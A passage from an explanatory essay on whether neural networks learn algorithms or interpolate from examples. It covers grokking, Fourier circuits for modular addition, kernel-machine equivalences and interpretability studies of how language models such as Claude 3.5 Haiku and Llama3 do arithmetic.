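One explanation for the switch involves weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the network's weights. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, whereas a general procedure needs weights of roughly the same size however many examples there are. With enough examples, the general procedure needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it and it displaces the memorized answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues predicted two effects from this account and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized loses the ability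 after further training on a smaller dataset. In "semi-grokking", the late jump in accuracy stops short of full accuracy.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked only with weight decay or a similar constraint, but the network in Power and colleagues' million-step example generalized without weight decay. It trained on small random batches, and the resulting noise may have had a similar effect.

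The algorithm explains how the finished network answers new pairs, but explaining how training on 30% of the table led to that algorithm also requires a theory of training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that can represent the Fourier solution won't necessarily learn it, and that some existing theories assume the waves from the start.

### One algorithm behind different circuits

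In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described networks that add differently, using a circuit they called the "pizza". It averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles as the "clock" does. The midpoint lies along the line halfway between the points' directions, so it contains information about the sum, but it moves towards the centre as the points move apart. When they are nearly opposite each other, the signal almost vanishes and the network has to rely on other frequencies.

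The correct answer's score depends heavily on the difference between the two numbers in a pizza network, but only a little in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues devised a measure of how little the score depends on this difference, and found values of 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the measure to networks trained with several different learning rules and found values from 0.976 to 0.990, well within the clock range.

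If equally accurate networks use different circuits for modular addition, the claim that a network learned "the" algorithm needs qualifying. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones.

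Because 91 is 7 × 13, 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be computed from two smaller sums. Modulo 7, the two numbers are 1 and 2, which add to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add to 23, or 10. Each result narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset. The only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets is 10, the correct answer.

A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so networks cannot use this exact method. McCracken and colleagues propose that they instead use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie near one another on a dial. At frequency 14, for example, 0, 8 and 16 are neighbours. A neuron active on that part of the dial narrows the answer to a few candidates, and neurons at other frequencies narrow it further.

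They also use their theory to estimate how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies are enough, with 90% probability, to put the correct answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus 100 times larger, nine are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, usually without losing accuracy.

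These results support the wave description across many designs, but whether the networks learn a single algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. An approximate coset can be any run of neighbouring marks, up to the whole dial, so the template fits a wide range of circuits. Clocks and pizzas still have different intermediate states, and a researcher interested in those states would count two algorithms. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input coding were an exception to the slow growth in frequencies. The number of frequencies they used was about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

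The Fourier algorithm extends to tasks that look quite different. Power and colleagues note that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. The two tasks are therefore equivalent for a network whose inputs are only symbols, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that the same wave decomposition applies to both. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator learned to produce a picture of the sum from pictures of the two numbers. It also encoded the numbers as periodic features and combined them using the rules for adding angles. In the simplest version, each number always had the same picture, which made the task close to the one with symbols.

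### The argument from size

A more general argument for algorithms does not require looking inside the network. If a system answers more questions than it has room to store answers for, it must be doing something other than looking them up. The computer scientist Levesque developed this argument in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* as a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a book without understanding the language.

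Levesque adapted Searle's Chinese Room argument to addition. A person who cannot add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up their sum in a book. The book would need 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so it could not exist. A second book, about as long as a pamphlet, describes column addition, including what to carry. Levesque argues that anyone who memorizes this second book has learned to add. It also contains a small table of single-digit sums, so an algorithm can include lookup as one of its steps.

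The size argument does not work for addition modulo 113, because the complete table has only 12,769 entries and would easily fit in the network. In this case, the network's success on held-out pairs rules out lookup.

The argument is much stronger for ordinary addition. A table for all pairs of numbers with up to eight digits has 10^16 entries and would take up about 34 petabytes. No existing model could hold it, since even a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up only 2 terabytes, about 17,000 times less.

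Small networks are stronger evidence of this. Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and correctly answered all 10,000 held-out test pairs. At 32 bits per parameter, it could have stored fewer than 60 such sums. However, entrants tuned the designs by hand, for instance by placing the digits along an arc in advance, so some of the solution did not come from training. Random pairs also seldom require carrying through many columns in a row, and the challenge adds only ten special cases to check such extremes.

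Even if a network could not have memorized every answer, it may not have learned the correct algorithm. *Learning to Execute* (2014) describes alternatives that need little memory, such as memorizing all sums of two-digit numbers and adding longer numbers in blocks of two digits without carrying between them. This method needs a table of only 10,000 entries and would correctly add about one in eight random pairs of eight-digit numbers. High accuracy rules out this shortcut, but other mixtures of memorization and calculation could do better. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that the language model Gemma-2-2b does not use general rules even for adding two numbers.

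The size argument also doesn't rule out interpolation, because interpolation can be just as compact. Suppose a system stores the sums for four examples: 0 + 0, 100 + 0, 0 + 100 and 100 + 100. It treats each pair as a corner of a square and answers a new pair by averaging the four sums, giving more weight to closer corners. For 30 + 50, the weights are 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, so the weighted average of 0, 100, 100 and 200 is 80. This method gives the exact sum for every pair in the square. If 99,999,999 replaces 100 in the stored examples, the same four corners cover all 10^16 pairs of whole numbers with up to eight digits.

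This system predicts only from similarity to examples and never carries a digit. It works because it represents numbers in a space where position corresponds to size. A language model receives digits or groups of digits, so it would first have to convert them into precise enough positions, and that conversion might itself require an algorithm. The number of possible inputs therefore limits the share of answers a network can have stored, but it doesn't establish whether the network computes new ones by similarity or by some other procedure.

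### A task with no larger inputs

Researchers can look for differences between methods of ordinary addition by testing longer numbers. They cannot do this with modular addition, because the network has only 113 number symbols and none for larger numbers. Nanda and colleagues tested every pair outside the training set, so the network's behaviour on the whole task is already known.

All the procedures listed in the first section, such as counting up one step at a time, would produce that behaviour. Some kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to training examples, also learn modular addition. The claim that the network uses the Fourier algorithm therefore depends on evidence from inside the network, namely the few frequencies, the summed angle in the hidden layer and the effects of removing them. This evidence counts strongly against memorized answers and step-by-step counting,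 but researchers disagree about how far internals can identify an algorithm.

It counts less clearly against similarity. The score in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between two points on the circle, one for the computed sum and one for the candidate answer, and cosine is a standard measure of similarity between vectors. The network chooses its answer by finding the closest match, although it compares the sum with candidate answers rather than with stored training pairs.

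## The case that the two are one explanation

A network that adds two angles and then picks the closest candidate answer is both running an algorithm and measuring similarity. Some researchers argue more broadly that learning a rule and interpolating from examples are often the same calculation written in two ways, which is provably true for some simple statistical models.

### A line as a rule and as a comparison

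Psychologists have long disagreed about how people learn relationships between quantities, such as the pressure on a car's accelerator and the car's speed. Some think people estimate an explicit function, such as a straight line. Others think people remember examples and expect similar inputs to have similar outputs. Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues argue in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (2008) that these are two views of one solution.

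The argument rests on a known equivalence between two statistical methods. Bayesian linear regression gives every possible line a probability and updates the probabilities as data arrive. A Gaussian process uses a kernel instead of lines. The kernel sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its kernel scores with the training examples.

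Suppose an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 5, with no noise. The only line through both points is 3x − 1, which gives 29 when x is 10. A Gaussian process with the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ reaches the same answer without using the line:

1. Score the training inputs against each other: K(1, 1) = 2, K(1, 2) = 3 and K(2, 2) = 5.
2. Find the weights that reproduce the training outputs. The equations 2a + 3b = 2 and 3a + 5b = 5 give a = −5 and b = 4.
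3. Score the new input against each example: K(10, 1) = 11 and K(10, 2) = 21.
4. Add the weighted scores: −5 × 11 + 4 × 21 = 29.

For any x, the weighted sum is −5(1 + x) + 4(1 + 2x), which simplifies to 3x − 1. This kernel corresponds to a regression whose intercept and slope each have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The two methods also agree when the outputs are noisy. With a noise variance of 1, both predict about 17.3 at x = 10.

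A different kernel gives different predictions from the same two examples. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) is 1 for identical inputs and almost zero for inputs more than two units apart. It fits both training points exactly, with weights of about 0.19 and 4.93, but its prediction returns to the default value of zero as x moves away from those points.

| New input | Kernel 1 + xx′, or the line | Gaussian kernel |
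|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.0 |

Both columns come from comparing the new input with the same examples, but they use different kernels to measure similarity, which is why only one extends the line.

One can object that 1 + xx′ hardly measures similarity, because it scores 10 as more similar to 2 than 2 is to itself, and the negative weight moves the prediction away from one of the examples. The equivalence holds for similarity in the technical sense of a kernel, which is much broader than resemblance.

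The argument also uses the word "rule" broadly. Griffiths and colleagues note that every kernel corresponds to a Bayesian regression, but the regression may need infinitely many terms, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. By Freeborn's criterion of economy, 3x − 1 is a rule because it is shorter than a long list of its values. A function with infinitely many adjustable terms may not meet that criterion.

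Within the range of the training data, even very different kernels can be hard to tell apart. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) compared the size of models' errors with the size of people's errors on various functions. The correlation with people's errors was 0.93 both for a quadratic kernel, which fits curves of a fixed form, and for a local kernel like the Gaussian one. Extrapolation reveals more about a learner's assumptions. An earlier similarity-based model predicted well between its examples but poorly beyond them, and its designers had to add a tendency towards straight lines to match human judgements.

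### Rules and similarity in one Bayesian model

Tenenbaum made a related argument about categories in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). He showed eight people a few numbers that fitted a hidden concept and asked how likely other numbers up to 100 were to fit it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers of similar size, with less confidence the further a number was from those they had seen.

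A single model reproduced both patterns. It had 5,083 candidate concepts, some mathematical, such as even numbers, and the rest intervals, such as 16 to 23. If a concept contains all n examples, its score is 1 divided by its size to the power n, so more examples increasingly favor small concepts over large ones. The model combines this score with the concept's initial probability. The chance that a new number fits is then the total probability of the concepts that contain it.

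The six powers of two from 2 to 64 are about 4,800 times as likely to produce the first set of examples as the 50 even numbers, since (50/6)⁴ is about 4,800. One concept gets nearly all the probability, and the predictions look like a rule. The interval from 16 to 23 is only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as likely to produce the second set as the interval from 15 to 24. Many overlapping intervals keep some probability, and averaging over them produces a gradient of similarity.

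The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's answers. A version that ignored the size of concepts, which amounts to pure similarity, accounted for 74%. A version that always chose the smallest concept containing the examples, which amounts to pure rule learning, accounted for 47%.

Tenenbaum's result unifies rules and similarity at Marr's computational level, which describes what the learner computes. He suggests that the distinction may still hold at the algorithmic level, with separate brain circuits for the two special cases. The dispute about neural networks also concerns the algorithmic level, so his result doesn't settle it.

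The model also depends on the concepts it starts with. Without the mathematical concepts on its list, the model would treat 16, 8, 2 and 64 as a sample from a wide interval and accept 33. The list of concepts has the same role here as the kernel in regression.

### Domingos's formula

In 2020, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos derived a formula that seems to extend the argument to all neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, give the proof. It has four main steps:

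1. For any input x, list how much the network's output would change if each weight increased slightly. Call this list g(x).
2. Correcting an error on a training example xₙ moves the weights along g(xₙ), by an amount that depends on the size of the error.
3. This move also changes the output for x, in proportion to the dot product of g(x) and g(xₙ). The dot product is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction.
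4. Adding up these changes over all the examples and the whole of training gives the difference between the network's initial and final outputs.

The total of the dot products for x and xₙ over training is the path kernel, K(x, xₙ). Domingos's formula then expresses the trained network as

f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁(x)K(x, x₁) + … + a_N(x)K(x, x_N)

where f₀ is the untrained network and aₙ(x) reflects the average error on example n during training. On this description, the network compares the new input with every training example and adds up the results.

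The line 3x − 1 is a simple case. If the network has only an intercept and a slope, g(x) is the pair (1, x), and the dot product for x and x′ is 1 + xx′, the kernel from the regression example. Gradient descent that starts with the intercept and slope at zero ends at this line, and the errors accumulated on the two examples give the weights −5 and 4.

The main objection arises because g(x) changes as the network's weights change in larger networks. An ordinary kernel machine has one fixed weight for each training example, but in Domingos's formula that weight depends on the new input, or query. Suppose the error on an example is 10 early in training and 1 later. One query has a dot product with the example of 1 early and 0 later, and another has 0 early and 1 later. The path kernel is 1 for both queries, but the example contributes ten times as much to the prediction for the first.

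Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret. The form of the equation also guarantees very little once the weights can vary with the query, because almost any function could be written in that form with suitable weights. Courtois and colleagues prefer to leave the errors and dot products inside the sum over time. In that version, the change in the network at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, but the finished network need not be one.

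Domingos also assumed infinitely small steps and training on all the data at once. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to training with finite steps on random batches, and to momentum, RMSprop and Adam, three common refinements of this method. With momentum, which carries part of each weight change into later steps, the influence of past errors fades exponentially. RMSprop and Adam rescale the step for each weight, so weights whose gradients have been large count for less in the similarity score.

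The extended formula describes the average output over many random choices of batches, with an error proportional to the step size, so it doesn't describe any single trained network exactly. It also requires smooth networks. Strictly speaking, this excludes networks whose units replace negative totals with zero, such as the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

### What the formula cannot separate

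The derivation assumes only that gradient descent trained the network, so it applies whether or not the network learned an algorithm. Courtois and colleagues give examples of both.

They studied a task with rows of 128 digits, each 0 or 1. At each position, the network had to output 1 if the number of ones so far was odd and 0 if it was even. A simple algorithm solves this by keeping a running count modulo 2, and they designed a network that could run this algorithm with the right weights. They trained it on 10,000 rows, each with exactly ten ones.

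When the network was wide enough, it learned the correct algorithm, and its error was about 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty ones. A version with extra layers had an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with ten ones and 10⁻² on rows with twenty. When one layer's filters were made slightly wider, the network didn't learn the task at all. Domingos's reasoning leads to the same kind of formula for all of these networks, so we can't use the formula to tell which of them learned to count.

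Courtois and colleagues nonetheless take the formula to suggest that networks will predict well near their training data, with no reason to expect the same further away. They cite a larger network, trained to fill in shapes from their outlines, that failed on shapes much more complex than those in training. This is good evidence about that network, but the formula doesn't imply such a limit, since predictions made with the kernel 1 + xx′ are correct at any distance from the two examples.

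The formula is also difficult to treat as an alternative to an algorithm. Finding the path kernel for a new input x requires g(x) at every stage of training, and computing g(x) means running the network on x. If the network carries out an algorithm, the steps of that algorithm are part of calculating similarity.

We can still learn about a particular network from its kernel. In one experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on either side of a line. They found that training had distorted the space near the line so that most of the examples closest to a point, as scored by the kernel, shared a label. They learned this by inspecting the kernel, which differs from network to network, while the formula is the same for all of them.

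### Kernel machines that learn modular addition

The best evidence that the two explanations can coincide comes from a system built as a kernel machine. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a Recursive Feature Machine, which alternates between fitting a kernel machine and changing how it measures similarity. They trained it on modular arithmetic, mostly modulo 61. For that modulus, they encoded each pair of numbers as 122 coordinates, two of them 1 and the rest 0.

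A matrix M sets how much each coordinate, or pair of coordinates, counts when the machine compares two inputs. At the start, M treats all coordinates alike. The machine then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine that reproduces every training answer exactly, with M determining the similarity scores.
2. At each training example, measure how strongly the machine's outputs respond to small changes in each input coordinate. Multiply these responses together in pairs and average the products over the examples. The resulting matrix is the average gradient outer product.
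3. Use the square root of this matrix as the new M.

The machine has no layers and is not trained by gradient descent. Training error was zero in every round because step 1 solves for the weights exactly. Test accuracy was near zero for the first several rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The error on test pairs also stayed flat at first, even when measured only on the score for the correct answer. The machine learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division this way.

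This is grokking in a system that interpolates in every round, whether it fails on new pairs or answers all of them correctly. Only M and the weights fitted to it changed between rounds.

By the end, M had a striped pattern that the researchers call block-circulant. The block of M that compares the first number of one pair with the second number of the other was circulant, meaning that each row was the row above shifted one place to the right, so each entry depended only on the difference between the two numbers. For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers to turn multiplication into addition.

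An example modulo 5 shows why this pattern helps. The sums 3 + 4 and 1 + 1 both have remainder 2. Subtracting the second number of each sum from the first number of the other gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 4 = −3, which is also 2 modulo 5, so the machine adds the same matrix entry twice. For 3 + 4 and 1 + 2, which have different remainders, the same subtractions give 1 and 2, so it adds two different entries.

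In general, the two differences are equal if and only if the pairs have the same remainder, and the total then counts one entry twice. One of the kernels that Mallinar and colleagues used squares this total. If the entries are scattered randomly around zero, two unrelated entries often partly cancel, so by a rough calculation, pairs with the same remainder score about twice as high on average as other pairs.

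Almost any circulant pattern should have this effect, and the experiments support this. When Mallinar and colleagues built the features from a random circulant matrix, an ordinary kernel machine learned the task without updating M. It even outperformed the machine that learned its own features.

Neural networks seem to benefit from the same structure. Trained networks with one hidden layer also had circulant patterns in their weights. With 17.5% of the table for training, a network whose inputs were transformed by a random circulant matrix reached full test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while a network with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

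The pattern in M also developed well before test accuracy rose. Its distance from a perfect circulant fell almost steadily over the first ten rounds, while the test error barely changed. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking cannot depend on weight decay or other features specific to neural networks. Weight decay could still be a cause of grokking in networks that use it.

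### The link to the Fourier algorithm

Mallinar and colleagues also prove that circulant features are connected to the Fourier algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. The proof relies on the standard result that multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix can change its height and position but not its frequency. Comparing numbers through a circulant matrix is therefore equivalent to breaking them into waves and treating each frequency separately.

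According to the theorem, a kernel machine with a squared kernel and a particular set of circulant matrices computes exactly the same function as a Fourier algorithm that uses every frequency. The two agree even on inputs that never occur in the task, such as lists containing fractions. This wider agreement makes the theorem significant, because any two methods that solve modular arithmetic agree on the ordinary inputs.

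However, the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The machine must train on every pair in the table, which leaves no new pairs to generalize to. It also needs a separate matrix for each possible answer, and the researchers chose these matrices, whereas the Recursive Feature Machine learns a single matrix for all answers. The researchers only conjecture that the same mechanism explains success after training on part of the table. The theorem therefore makes the link plausible but doesn't prove that the trained machine had learned the Fourier algorithm.

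Mallinar and colleagues report that the features in their kernel machines and networks are not confined to a few directions. This fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks of the same simple design use nearly all the available frequencies. A complete lookup table uses every frequency, so this version of the algorithm is harder to distinguish from a table than the five-frequency version Nanda and colleagues found.

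Even a complete proof of equivalence would show that the two compute the same function, but it might not settle whether they compute it by the same steps, as with the two methods of comparing pairs of faces. The kernel machine, run as written, compares a new pair with each training pair and adds the weighted scores. The transformer stores nothing corresponding to those separate comparisons, and it has an intermediate state for the sum of the two angles.

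### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The first round of the Recursive Feature Machine fails because its measure of similarity doesn't suit the task. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, identify a class of tasks on which kernel machines fail for the same reason. They consider inputs made of separate components, such as a colour and a shape, and representations in which similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

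They prove that the output of a kernel machine with such a representation on a new input can only be a sum of values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. If the input has two components, a new pair contains no combination seen in training, so the output is one value for the first component plus one for the second. On its training pairs, the machine can also add a value for the specific pair, which lets it fit any training data perfectly.

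This rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. The machine learns from some pairs whether two items belong together, then must judge the new pairs AC, DF, AF and DC. AC and DF match, so they need positive scores, while AF and DC need negative ones. But the scores for AC and DF add up to the values of A and D in first position plus the values of C and F in second position. The scores for AF and DC have the same total, so the machine must get at least one of the four pairs wrong.

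The result also explains the first round on modular addition, where similarity depends only on how many numbers two pairs share. The machine's score for each possible answer to a new pair is a value for the first number plus a value for the second. Over the whole table, these scores add up to the same total for the correct answers as for the answers one higher, so the correct answer cannot have the highest score for every pair.

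The machine can still solve some tasks that seem to need a conditional rule. In one example, a context cue determines which of two features decides the answer. The machine can learn a value for each combination of context and feature, and the sum of these values gives the right answer for a new combination of the two features. It fails when a familiar feature appears with a cue for the first time, even if that feature has already appeared with another cue that has the same meaning.

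A kernel machine can also distort a rule it can represent. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave items hidden values from −4 to 4 and trained a machine to add the values of two items, using only pairs in which at least one item had the value 0. In one case, the representation devoted 40% of its content to each item and 20% to the specific pair. The machine fitted its training pairs perfectly but gave two thirds of the correct sum for new pairs, so 3 + 3 came out as 4. This happened because part of what it learned was tied to specific training pairs and didn't carry over to others.

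Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. By their formula, the machine would give 89% of the correct sum if training included every pair containing at least one of four suitable values. They found similar shrinkage in image networks that added the values of two pictures, and the shrinkage generally decreased as the training set covered more values. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their exact size. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models.

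The additive limit applies only while the representation stays fixed. In another experiment, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks to judge whether two items belonged to the same group, varying only the size of the starting weights. Networks with large starting weights, which stay close to a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, failed on new pairs. Networks with small starting weights changed their internal representations more during training and succeeded. Their hidden units had learned to give equivalent items the same weights.

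One can describe a successful network as interpolating in a space where A, B and C lie close together. But similarity between the inputs cannot explain how they came to be close, because A was no more similar to C than to F at the start. A and C instead shared relations to other items, such as B. Chang and colleagues' coverage and the clusters they found inside their networks rest on the same kind of evidence. Rules and similarity can therefore be two descriptions of the same prediction once the representation is given, but this doesn't explain how a network learns a representation in which similar inputs have the same answer.

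## The case for approximate and mixed mechanisms

A network may also do something between interpolating and running an exact algorithm, or do both at once for the same question. Much of the evidence for this comes from language models doing ordinary addition, where researchers have found rough estimates, small lookup tables and the rotations of the Fourier algorithm, sometimes in the same model.

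### Two paths to one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in 2024, reaches its answers. They approximated the model's neurons with 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognizable pattern, such as mentions of Texas. For each prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others, then tested the map by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

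One of the prompts was the sum 36 + 59. According to an MIT article on the work, one path through the model added rough values, such as "40ish" and "60ish", to get about 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. A review of the paper describes the last-digit path as a lookup table, in which one feature responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

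The rough path resembles interpolation on the number line, where similar inputs have similar sums. The last-digit path looks up a single-digit sum, as column addition also does. Neither path gives the exact answer alone, but together they do whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

Lindsey and colleagues found another mixture when they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering Austin, and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. Alongside this two-step reasoning, the model used a shortcut that did not depend on first identifying the state.

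These examples show that mixed mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published the successes.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to study arithmetic more systematically in four open language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama3-8B, the paper's main example, receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

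Researchers looked for the parts of the model that mattered for arithmetic by running it on one prompt and replacing a single component's activation with that component's activation from another prompt. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the model then produced the answer at that position.

The researchers next set everything outside this circuit to its average activation. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the correct answer's score, where 0% is the score with every component averaged and 100% is the intact model's score. This is not 96% accuracy, because they used only prompts that the model already answered correctly.

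About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to preserve most of the score. Many of them responded to simple patterns:

- Some responded when the answer fell in a certain range. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers from 150 to 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range.
- Some responded to a property of one of the two numbers, such as being even. These often passed information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

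Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and the collection a "bag of heuristics", because the neurons contribute in no particular order. A bag can be much more precise than any heuristic in it. Suppose one neuron promotes answers from 150 to 180, another promotes answers from 140 to 165, and a third promotes answers ending in 8. The only number all three promote is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

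The researchers wrote a program that matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic covered. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a prompt's own heuristics brought accuracy close to zero.

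This is strong evidence that the neurons matter where their patterns apply, but weaker evidence that the heuristics fully describe the mechanism, because they don't explain the model's mistakes well. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might fail on prompts covered by too few heuristics, but the prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed prompts, so it would not reliably predict which sums the model gets wrong.

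Nikankin and colleagues studied versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found that the heuristics accumulated gradually. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas Nanda and colleagues' modular addition networks switched from memorizing to computing. However, Nikankin and colleagues examined only versions that were already good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier switch.

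### Rotation on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized language models and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and others cycle at several fixed periods. For example, a circle with period 10 tracks the last digit and one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, according to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI.

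Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating along these circles, as the "clock" networks do for modular addition. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. Ignoring full turns, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 95 and all other numbers ending in 5 are.

If the steadily growing coordinate were precise, a model could add two numbers with it alone, by adding their positions on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark report preliminary results suggesting that GPT-J would be much less accurate this way because the coordinate is noisy. They conjecture that models use rotation to gain precision, much as people add with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

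### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic without a robust algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms. Both studies include GPT-J, so differences between the models studied can't fully explain the disagreement.

Much of the conflict may come from describing the same mechanism at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be detecting one position on the circle with period 10, and one that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be detecting a range of the steadily growing coordinate. The bag of heuristics would then be how a model converts positions on a helix into an answer. In McCracken and colleagues' similar account of modular addition, each neuron narrows the answer to a few candidates, and together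 the neurons carry out the Fourier algorithm.

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this account. The estimating path corresponds to the steadily growing coordinate, and the last-digit path to the circle with period 10. But none of these studies traced both the paths and the helix in the same model, so the correspondence is only suggestive.

The rotation account and the bag of heuristics would differ even if the neurons read the helix. In the rotation account, a model first represents the sum as a position on the helix and then finds the matching answer. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron can respond to the two inputs separately, without any shared representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed a model's output by moving its activations towards another number's position on the helix. This shows that the helix affects the answer, but moving an input number would also change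 the output of a bag of heuristics whose neurons read their inputs from the helix.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute to arithmetic but argue that they are only part of a more complex mechanism. They also caution that they chose the heuristic categories themselves and that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

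A model that adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit doesn't follow the column method, but the rules of arithmetic still determine which answer is correct. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this relationship is general. In Marr's terms, symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problem at the computational level, while neural networks approximate the solution at the algorithmic level.

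Their argument starts from human thought. People can combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, and researchers used to infer from this that the mind works with symbols. Neural networks now have similar abilities. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2 had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. These abilities are therefore not sufficient evidence that either people or networks use a symbolic mechanism.

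On this view, symbolic systems remain important because they generated much of the data that networks learn from, including language and computer code. The view also helps explain why both people and language models judge an argument's validity less accurately when its content conflicts with what they know about the world. A procedure that followed only the argument's logical form would not be affected by its content.

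A symbolic description of addition fits every network that adds correctly, so we can't use it to predict where a particular network will fail. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues recognize this and call for more research on networks' internal mechanisms.

### Approximate symbols inside networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks' activation vectors have the structure of symbols in particular positions. In the sentence "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" occupies the position of subject. Their method has five steps:

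1. Assign one vector to each symbol and another to each position.
2. Combine a symbol with its position by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) give a grid with the rows 2, 6 and 1, 3.
3. Add the grids for all the symbols, then convert the total into a vector of the right size with a single linear transformation.
4. Adjust the vectors and the transformation until the results are as close as possible to the network's own activation vectors.
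5. Put the results into the network in place of its own vectors, and check whether it still gives the right output.

This form is restrictive. For instance, if positions are numbered from the left, the vector for the letters QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ. An ordinary network's design does not force its vectors to satisfy such equations, so a close fit is informative.

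McCoy and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the parts of the input that varied. With the best choice of positions, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

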